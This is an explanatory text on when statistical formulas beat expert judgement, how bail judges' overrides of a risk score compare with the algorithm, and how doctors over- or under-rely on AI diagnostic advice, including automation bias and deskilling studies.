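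Unlike equal weights, fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes's rule of thumb is that a regression needs at least 15 or 20 cases per fact before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. The study of grades had 90 students and ten facts, or nine students per fact, and equal weights predicted better (0.60 versus 0.57). The MMPI study had 78 patients per score, and fitted weights predicted much better (0.46 versus 0.34).

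Equal weights can be clearly worse than fitted weights when there is plenty of data and some facts matter much more than others. If only one of ten unrelated facts predicts the outcome, the equally weighted sum of all ten correlates with the outcome less than a third as strongly as that fact alone. Equal weights also work poorly unless each fact points the same way throughout its range. Body temperature fails this test, because both very high and very low readings are dangerous. A modeller could use the distance from normal temperature instead, but would need to know enough medicine to do so.

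Problems also arise when a good score on one measure tends to go with a poor score on another. In the example of grades and test scores, if *r* were −0.5, the correlation between the two formulas would fall to 0.50, and the choice of weights would matter a great deal. Dawes and colleagues say such complications are uncommon in the fields they reviewed, where good signs tend to go together.

Even a sensible formula can predict poorly when its data are badly scaled. In the bankruptcy study, formulas built to imitate the loan officers were right about 72% of the time, slightly less often than the officers. This was the only published exception to the success of imitation that Dawes knew of. Goldberg noticed that many of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled the ratios and rebuilt the formulas, 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they imitated.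 Dawes adds that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly without any weights.

### The best prediction for a group

These studies show that experts are often inconsistent and weight facts poorly. Recht argues mathematically that both flaws must make their predictions less accurate, whatever the subject.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of *N* prisoners a probability *p* of reoffending. The outcome *y* is 1 if the prisoner reoffends and 0 if not. A scoring rule *S*(*p*, *y*) assigns a penalty to each prediction, and the forecaster's score is the average penalty over all prisoners.

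The first step is to group prisoners whose recorded data are identical. A mechanical rule must give everyone in a group the same prediction, because it has nothing to tell them apart by. Call the data *x*, the number of prisoners in the group *n*ₓ, the prediction *p*ₓ and the share who reoffend *q*ₓ. The average penalty is then a sum over groups:

average penalty = Σ (*n*ₓ/*N*) · [*q*ₓ · *S*(*p*ₓ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) · *S*(*p*ₓ, 0)]

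Each group has its own bracket, so the forecaster can choose the best prediction for one group without affecting the others. Under any scoring rule, the best prediction depends only on *q*ₓ, the rate at which people with those data reoffend, because that is the only fact about the prisoners inside the bracket.

The *Brier score* is a common scoring rule that uses the squared error, (*p* − *y*)², so lower scores are better. For one group, leaving out the subscripts, the bracket becomes

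*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the prediction. The squared term is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the best prediction for a group is its outcome rate.

Suppose 70 of 100 prisoners reoffend. A rule that gives every prisoner a 0.7 probability of reoffending has an error of 0.3 for those 70 and 0.7 for the other 30, so its Brier score (mean squared error) is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If an expert instead predicts 0.9 for a random half of the group and 0.5 for the rest, her average prediction is still right, but each prediction is 0.2 away from the group's rate. This noise has a variance of 0.2² = 0.04, which increases her Brier score to 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25.

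Poor weighting adds a separate loss. If the expert underrates this group and says 0.8 or 0.4 at random, her average prediction is 0.6 instead of 0.7. She loses another 0.1², or 0.01, and scores 0.26. Making her consistent would remove only the 0.04 she loses to inconsistency.

The result can reverse if the two halves really do reoffend at different rates. Suppose 90% of the first half and 50% of the second reoffend. She then scores 0.09 on the first half and 0.25 on the second, an average of 0.17, and beats the rule by 0.04. If the true rates were 80% and 60%, her predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 would exaggerate the difference, and she would score 0.21, the same as the rule.

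Recht concludes that statistical rules are more accurate than clinical intuition "almost by definition", but the argument shows only that nobody can beat the true outcome rates using just the recorded data. In practice, a formula has to estimate those rates from past cases. For a group with a true rate of 70%, an estimate from *n* earlier prisoners adds an expected loss of 0.21/*n*. This is about 0.002 with 100 earlier prisoners, but 0.042 with five, which is slightly more than the expert lost through noise.

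Small groups are hard to avoid. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts about prisoners define more than two million possible groups, and he had records of at most 3,000 men. Adding up the facts makes the groups larger, but it adds the assumption that everyone with the same total can be treated alike, which might be wrong. We therefore need studies like those in the meta-analyses to find out whether a real formula beats a real expert.

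### Judging by averages

Recht derives this result partly to object to how people use it. He calls the contest between experts and formulas "a rigged game". Once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score, the best strategy is to learn the averages, which is what statistical methods do. He calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of measure determines the best procedure. Meehl's limits on the outcomes and the data also suit a machine.

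Meehl anticipated a similar objection in 1954. He accepted that a clinician may notice something unusual that no table includes, such as a broken leg that will keep a man from his weekly trip to the cinema. But he held that when a clinician says "This one is different," others can check the claim by collecting all the cases in which he says so and counting how often he is right. If he is right less often than the table in those cases, they should ignore his certainty.

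The expert who splits the group of 100 prisoners is making such a claim. To test it, someone writes down which half she puts each prisoner in and later counts how many in each half reoffend. If about 35 in each half do, her split was no better than chance, but if the counts are 45 and 25, she has found something that was not in the records. Dawes and colleagues suggest adding such a judgement to the formula as a new input, so that it gets a suitable weight.

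This possibility also weakens the objection that scoring by averages guarantees the formula will win. The expert who scores 0.17 beats the formula on that same measure. Anyone with real information can score better on average, even if nobody could have written that information down beforehand. Experts rarely won the actual comparisons, which suggests that their departures from the formula seldom reflected enough such information. Recht himself asks how one could compare two decision-makers except by "the body of their work", and he offers no other measure of who predicts better.

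Allport objected that a group's rate is not any one person's chance. Grove and Meehl answer objections of this kind with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between two revolvers. One has a bullet in one of its six chambers, and the other has bullets in five. The prisoner will either live or die, but he would be foolish not to care which revolver he picks up.

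The story is convincing because everybody knows the odds for each revolver. But a patient belongs to many groups at once, and each may have a different rate. Grove and Meehl use Meehl himself as an example. His chance of dying within a year would start from the rate for white men of 75, rise because of his damaged heart valve, and fall again because he walked five miles a day and had given up smoking. Each added fact makes the group more like him but leaves fewer people to estimate the rate from. Deciding when to stop adding facts takes judgement, even if a formula does everything after that.

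Recht's objection is stronger when applied to decisions. He points out that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the evaluation leaves out, and that the person affected cares more about her own case than about the average. A parole board might release a man early so that he can see his dying mother. If he then reoffends, the Brier score counts the release as a mistake and leaves out the benefit of the visit. A different scoring rule could include that benefit, and Recht's derivation would still apply, but someone would first have to decide how much the visit was worth and record it.

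Meehl's reply cannot settle a question of that kind, because we cannot work out how much a visit to a dying parent should matter by counting outcomes. His reply also depends on seeing the outcomes. If the board keeps a prisoner in prison whenever the expert says "This one is different", nobody learns which of these prisoners would have reoffended, so her claim goes untested.

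## When an expert should override a formula

An override is a human decision to depart from a model's recommendation. In Meehl's best-known example of a good override, which Recht retells, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so an actuarial table predicts that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows that should put the chance of his going near zero.

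This override is sound partly because the table has no entry for broken legs, so the expert is not counting the same fact twice. The broken leg is also clearly decisive. Anyone can tell without statistics that a man who has just broken his leg will probably stay at home. This matters because the record of Glotz's Fridays may not include any broken legs to learn from.

The rarity of broken legs also matters, because a common fact could not be so decisive. Suppose Glotz is tired on 50 Fridays out of 100. He misses the cinema on only 10 of the 100, so even if he is tired on all 10, he still goes on 40 of the 50 Fridays when he is tired. An expert who sees him yawning should still predict that he will go.

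A new fact can make Glotz much less likely to go to the cinema without justifying an override. If he has a cold and his chances of going fall to 60%, the better yes-or-no prediction is still "yes". The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of his going, so a fact justifies an override only if it is more than nine times as common on Fridays when he stays at home as on Fridays when he goes. A broken leg easily meets this condition, but most things an expert might notice about a person do not.

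The feeling that "this one is different" is much weaker grounds for an override. If a parole officer has this feeling about a prisoner but cannot say what caused it, nobody can check whether the cause is rare or decisive. The cause might even be something the formula already includes, such as the prisoner's age, and the officer would then be counting it twice. Some of these feelings do turn out to be right, which is why Meehl wanted someone to record how often they were.

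### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a rule makes yes-or-no predictions and is right in 80% of all cases, and an expert overrides it in 10% of them. Let *r* be the share of the overridden cases in which the rule would have been right. Because there are only two possible answers, the expert is wrong whenever the rule would have been right, and right whenever it would have been wrong. In the overridden cases she is therefore right with frequency 1 − *r*, and overall accuracy changes by

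0.10 × [(1 − *r*) − *r*] = 0.10 × (1 − 2*r*).

The table shows the result for 1,000 cases, of which she overrides 100.

| *r* | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 70 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 76% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 74% |

Overrides help only if the rule is right less than half the time in the cases the expert picks. If she picked cases at random, the rule would be right in about 80% of them, its usual accuracy. If it is right in only 70% of the cases she picks, she has some skill at finding cases where the rule is less reliable. But reversing its predictions would still lower accuracy in those cases from 70% to 30%. She would do more good by marking them as uncertain.

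The same arithmetic limits how often anyone can usefully override a rule. Suppose a rule is wrong in 5% of cases and an expert overrides it in 12%. Even if she catches every error, she reverses 7 right answers for every 5 wrong ones. An expert who overrides a rule more than twice as often as it is wrong will always lower its accuracy.

These figures treat all errors as equally bad, but how often an override needs to be right depends on which error it risks. In the screening example at the start, a missed disease was 19 times as bad as a needless recall, so the hospital recalled anyone with more than a 5% chance of being sick. A doctor who recalls patients the model would have sent home does more good than harm if more than 5% of them are sick, so the model could have been right about nearly 95% of them. If she sends home patients the model would have recalled, she does more good than harm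 only if fewer than 5% of them are sick, which means she must be right about more than 95% of them.

### Where experts can learn to spot exceptions

Some experts have good intuitions that they cannot explain. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could tell that babies were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not describe how they knew, but researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a range of signs. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

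The example comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied its successes, first among commanders of firefighting crews. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accepted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that contains the answer.

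Skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain signs that reliably predict certain outcomes, and an expert who has had the chance to learn those signs through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Neonatal nurses can develop this skill because infections have early signs, and a nurse who suspects an infection soon finds out whether the baby is ill. Experienced fire commanders can likewise learn the signs that a building is about to collapse.

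Stock pickers fail the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Long-range political forecasters fail it too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed such forecasts for years and found that highly educated specialists were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. More practice would not have helped the specialists, because there were too few reliable patterns to learn.

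Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

Many professions meet the conditions for some tasks but not for others. In a 1992 review, James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be skilled at checking unpaid invoices but much less skilled at sensing fraud, so a job title is a poor guide to whose overrides to accept.

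An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether they should override a formula. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain about each new candidate. People feel confident when the information they have fits together, even if it is flimsy, and they cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from experience or from a mental shortcut.

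An expert can be skilled under Kahneman and Klein's conditions and still do worse than a formula. A regular environment also makes it easier to build a good formula. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to win where the signs are weak, because people miss them or use them inconsistently, and where outcomes are almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention lapses. An override can help only if the expert has learned something that the formula lacks. Even then, the advantage may not last. Researchers identified the signs nurses used to detect infection and taught those signs to new nurses, and someone could also add such signs to a formula.

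### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

American bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. They have little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they may never hear what happened to the defendants they released and cannot find out whether those they jailed would have stayed out of trouble.

An influential study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), showed that an algorithm could do substantially better than bail judges working alone. But courts that use such algorithms usually let the judge make the final decision, so they also need to know whether the judge's overrides improve on the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examined this question in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The detailed figures below come from the 2023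 working paper, which has the same main result as the journal version.

The city's risk score adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions. It predicts two kinds of misconduct, missing a court date and being arrested again before the case ends. Judges saw the scores with a recommendation to release or detain, and could override the recommendation for any reason. Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

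The simple test for yes-or-no predictions does not work here. Only about 29% of the high-risk defendants whom judges released later committed misconduct, so predicting misconduct for all of them would have been wrong about most. A recommendation to jail them reflects a view that misconduct does more harm than needless detention, and a judge might override it just because she weighs those harms differently.

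To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, building on a method that Kleinberg and colleagues had also used. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the algorithm releases the 80 with the lowest risk scores. They then compared the share of each released group that committed misconduct. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. She can have a lower rate only if she is better at identifying risky defendants.

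Some of the algorithm's 80 will be people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*: past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. It also affected the Pennsylvania parole study, which had no parole outcomes for the prisoners the board kept in prison.

Leaving out the jailed defendants would be unfair to the judges. If the judges were good at spotting dangerous people with low scores and jailed them, the remaining low-scoring defendants would behave well, and the algorithm's low scores would look accurate because of the judges' skill. Guessing the missing outcomes does not solve the problem either. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all the jailed defendants would have behaved well or that all would have offended.

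Angelova and colleagues instead relied on judges' rotating shifts, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see 12% of those they release commit misconduct, while judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives 14%, an estimate for the entire group, including defendants whom some judges jailed. The researchers repeated this for a range of score cut-offs.

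The estimate assumes that the line continues in the same direction, but the researchers did not have to extend it far, because in most of the lower-scoring groups at least one judge released everyone. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favourable to judges about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### Most overrides hurt, but some judges did better

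In the main analysis, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done releasing the same share of defendants. On average, their decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the margin of error for that estimate runs from about 40% to 97%.

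The working paper also reports that releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9% to 14.7%, a difference only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the estimate. But total misconduct would have risen from about 132 to 147 cases per 1,000 defendants, because the judges had released only 83% of them.

The algorithm that beat most of the judges was a simple points system. Angelova and colleagues also tested a machine-learning model like the one Kleinberg and colleagues had developed, using the same facts about each defendant. This model lowered the misconduct rate by a further 0.4 percentage points on average, much less than the 2.4-percentage-point gap between the judges and the points system.

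About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, though with the usual margin of error the true share could be anywhere from none to about a fifth. According to the journal version, these judges were also fairer, which the working paper measures by comparing how often judges released white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Some judges do seem to have been consistently better than others. A judge whose early cases suggested a misconduct rate one percentage point above the algorithm's was on average 0.69 points above it in later cases. This does not by itself show that the best judges beat the algorithm.

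A court that wanted to let only the best judges override the algorithm would struggle to identify them reliably. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise, and neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted who did well. Former police officers were less likely to be in the "high-skill" group. The researchers put a judge in that group unless there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm, so it includes some judges who probably did not beat it.

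Still, comparing the two groups gives some idea of what makes an override useful. The judges in both overrode the algorithm equally often, for defendants with similar scores, and used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. The researchers built models that imitated each group's decisions from those inputs alone. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had, but the better judges outperformed theirs, which suggests that they were using something valuable that the algorithm lacked.

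Judges usually decided before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so most of what they knew came from a written report. The report included facts that the algorithm did not use. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although these facts barely predicted misconduct. They were also more willing than the better judges to release people court staff had flagged as a possible threat, although these warnings did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race.

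The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After hearing the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges lowered their release rates by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges hardly changed theirs. Across all judges, the extra detentions were mainly of defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing, and misconduct did not measurably decline. The violent crime was vivid, but unlike Glotz's broken leg, it was almost no help in predicting what the next person would do.

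Better predictions may explain only part of the better judges' lower misconduct rates. These judges also more often released people on condition that they accept supervision or drug or alcohol treatment, which may have kept some defendants out of trouble. If so, a court could get that benefit without letting anyone override the score, by attaching the same conditions to releases based on the algorithm.

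Evidence from other professions is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which managers who often overrode a hiring recommendation hired worse employees. In another, measurable differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat. But a third study found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, possibly because doctors know when a guideline does not fit.

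### Overrides that are not about the prediction

A judge whose released defendants have a high misconduct rate may be pursuing another aim rather than predicting badly. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but judges might still have other aims, and the researchers tested several.

Some judges might care about violent crime and not much about missed court dates. But when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. Others might accept more misconduct in return for smaller racial disparities. About a third of the judges had smaller disparities than the algorithm, but they tended to be the more accurate judges, so this trade-off does not explain the poor results. Judges might also be deliberately lenient towards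 some groups, but at least 74% did worse than the algorithm in every group the researchers defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge.

These checks cannot rule out every private motive. A judge who releases a few parents in each group so that they can care for their children would seem to predict poorly, although her reason is unrelated to prediction.

Judges may also consider whether a decision could harm them personally. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. A judge's ability to spot exceptions is unlikely to vanish before an election and then return, so some of the usual overrides probably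 depended on how much criticism the judge expected.

Following a recommendation can also protect a judge from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright suggests that judges feel less exposed to blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended the same decision. Because overriding the algorithm means giving up that protection, a judge may follow a score she has good reason to doubt.

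In other settings, experts may legitimately have aims besides accuracy. Judges may weigh several purposes when sentencing, and a risk score covers at most some of them. A doctor may likewise accept a prediction but reject the recommendation based on it, as Dr. Parker might with PE-TER's advice on blood thinners. A hospital that reviews overrides would therefore need to know whether the doctor doubted the prediction or disagreed about how to act on it, because the outcome can settle only the first kind of disagreement.

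## Trusting algorithmic advice too little and too much

In a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, bail judges followed the algorithm in 82% of cases. That figure does not show whether they used the algorithm well, because a judge can agree with it often and still override it in the wrong cases. Reliance is inappropriate when people follow wrong advice or reject right advice.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
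|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Person rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose software advises two doctors on the same 100 yes-or-no diagnoses and is right in 80 of them. The first doctor follows the 80 right recommendations and rejects the 20 wrong ones. The second rejects 20 of the right recommendations and follows all 20 wrong ones. Each doctor agrees with the software 80 times, so a hospital that tracked only agreement would see no difference between them, even though the first makes no mistakes and the second makes 40.

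Counting the share of decisions that were appropriate is better, but it still combines the two errors in one number. A doctor who accepted all the software's advice would score 80%, the same as the software, without catching any of its mistakes. Such mistakes seem hard to catch. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people who received advice without explanations overrode it only 40% of the time when it was wrong.

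### A measure in two parts

The table also leaves out what the doctor would have decided alone. If she already thought a patient had pneumonia and the software says the same, she has followed its advice without relying on it. Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023) therefore have people decide, show them the advice, and let them decide again. Their measure, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, uses only the cases in which either the person or the advice was right at first, but not both:

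relative AI reliance = (wrong at first, advice right, right in the end) / (wrong at first, advice right)

relative self-reliance = (right at first, advice wrong, right in the end) / (right at first, advice wrong)

For example, a doctor might start out wrong in 40 cases where the software is right, and correct herself in 30 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 75%. In 20 other cases she starts out right and the software is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 12, so her relative self-reliance is 60%.

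Neither number means much without the other. Someone who always takes the advice scores 100% and 0%, and someone who never takes it scores the reverse. On yes-or-no questions, a person who switched at random in 70% of disagreements would score about 70% and 30%. However often a person switches at random, the two scores add up to about 100%, so a higher total, such as the doctor's 135%, is evidence that the person can tell good advice from bad.

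A change in how people receive advice can make them better at accepting right advice but worse at rejecting wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people accepted more right advice when explanations showed examples than when explanations were based on features. However, people who saw examples also kept fewer of their own right answers than people who saw no explanation.

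The measure requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. The Hungarian radiologists did this when they read the mammogram before the software marked it, but many users see the advice immediately. Committing to an answer first may make people defend it more stubbornly. Researchers also use different terms for the same behaviour. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one on good advice shows "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

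### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgement to an algorithm that is known to be at least as accurate. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) studied it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In several of their experiments, people and a statistical model both predicted how well business students had done, using the same facts from the students' applications. Each person then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's predictions or a human's.

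People who had watched the model make predictions, and so had seen some of its errors, chose it less often than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it do better than the human. The choice should depend on how the model compares with the alternative, though it is reasonable to think somewhat less of a model after seeing it err. The human predictions had larger errors on average, but seeing those errors put people off human judgement much less.

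Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made estimates, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, and then received advice. Everyone received the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

weight given to advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

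Someone who first guesses 70 kg, is advised that the answer is 80 kg and settles on 74 kg has given the advice a weight of 40%. Participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

The two results are compatible because the experiments differed. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes before they used it. They also usually chose between an algorithm and other people, whereas many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to give up their own judgement to use the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues made people choose between an algorithm and their own estimate, the preference for the algorithm weakened. National security professionals who made forecasts for work gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

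Whether people trust algorithmic advice also depends on the kind of task. In a meta-analysis of 163 studies, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues (2025) concluded that people prefer AI to a human only if they believe both that the AI is more capable at the task and that the task does not call for attention to someone's individual circumstances. People might therefore welcome AI for detecting fraud but resist it for job interviews. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites evidence that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks.

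These conditions concern people's beliefs about a task, which can be mistaken. At Oregon, applicants' grade averages predicted success better than the admissions committee did, even though choosing graduate students seems to call for attention to each applicant. People may also make the opposite mistake and trust an algorithm with a task that only looks mechanical.

Most of this research measures a single choice or estimate, often by people with no stake in the subject. But professionals use the same software for months and see its errors repeatedly. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* warns that some doctors may grow reluctant to act on software that mislabels growths in the bowel or raises too many alerts, and that others may defer to it even when their own judgement is better.

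### Doctors who followed wrong advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when one could have recognised that it was wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of this bias, which the researchers ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each. Half the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

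Graders scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis without knowing each physician's group. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 84.9% for physicians given error-free advice and 73.3% for those given advice with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

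Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, and the cases were equally hard, then physicians who received wrong advice still made the right first diagnosis about 62% of the time. Many of them must have rejected the advice or never looked at it.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the lower scores may be the ordinary effect of wrong information. A physician would probably also do worse after reading a wrong laboratory result or hearing a colleague's wrong opinion. The registration of *Trust or Verify?* described a method that "precisely quantifies automation bias", but the trial varied only whether the advice was right, and everyone who received advice knew that it came from a machine.

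A control group given the same planted errors from a supposed human expert would show whether the drop in accuracy depends on the advice coming from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes such an experiment, in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. That result supports the reply, although it comes from different physicians and cases.

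The trial also had no group that worked without advice. The gap between its two groups therefore combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice:

gap = (score with right advice − score with no advice) + (score with no advice − score with flawed advice).

If the physicians would have scored 75% unaided, the error-free advice raised their scores by about 10 points and the flawed advice lowered them by less than 2. If they would have scored 84% unaided, almost the whole gap between the two groups came from the flawed advice lowering scores. A group of unaided physicians would also have shown whether people with this training could recognise the errors. The term "automation bias" applies only if they could.

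Other studies do compare people's aided and unaided performance. Sánchez reports that ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without an AI's prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. They evidently took the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice likewise lowered accuracy below its baseline.

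Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps partly reflect the help that correct suggestions gave, but it is hard to believe that trained radiologists reading alone would have been right only a fifth of the time, so wrong suggestions probably caused much of the drop. The software made errors far more often than products in clinical use do, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

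The reply to Qazi and colleagues, that doctors might have believed another doctor just as readily, affects the choice of remedy but does not make the errors less harmful to patients. If doctors accept wrong advice from any source, teaching them to distrust machines in particular may do little good and could lead them to reject correct advice from machines. The trial does not show that training is useless, because every physician in it had taken the course and nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done.

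### Signals about when to doubt the advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a signal that shows doctors which recommendations to doubt, which a general warning to be careful cannot do. They gave six cases to 72 physicians who had AI training, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases again contained serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

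Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups faced the same errors in the advice, which avoids the main problem of the earlier trial. The difference therefore reflects how the signals changed physicians' use of the advice rather than its accuracy.

It is less clear which part of the information helped. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so it could make physicians more or less cautious overall but could not help them locate errors. Only the rating and the traffic light could do that, and the trial had no group that saw one kind of signal without the other. The traffic light also gave physicians something close to a second opinion on the diagnosis. They may have done better because they examined doubtful recommendations more closely, or because they simply chose another answer when the light was red.

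Errors that researchers plant may be unusually easy for such a signal to detect. ChatGPT did not produce these errors itself, so three other models could well detect them. But when misleading training data cause ChatGPT to make a mistake, the other models may make the same mistake and approve the wrong answer. Physicians who had learned to depend on the signal might then check that answer less carefully than they would have without it.

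Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which also makes a warning more informative than it would be in ordinary use. For example, a signal might flag 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, it flags 450, of which 400 (89%) are wrong. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 135, of which 40 (30%) are wrong. In the second case, a doctor who rejected every flagged recommendation would reject 95 right ones to catch 40 errors. The flag would still be a useful reason to look again. The average score in the trial does not measure how often the signals led physicians to reject right advice, so a hospital would want both of Schemmer and colleagues' figures before adopting the signals.

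### What long use does to skill

A doctor can reject wrong advice only if she knows enough to see that it is wrong, so it matters whether using AI erodes her skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen with a box. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It measured how often colonoscopies done without the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The share fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced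 the software to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

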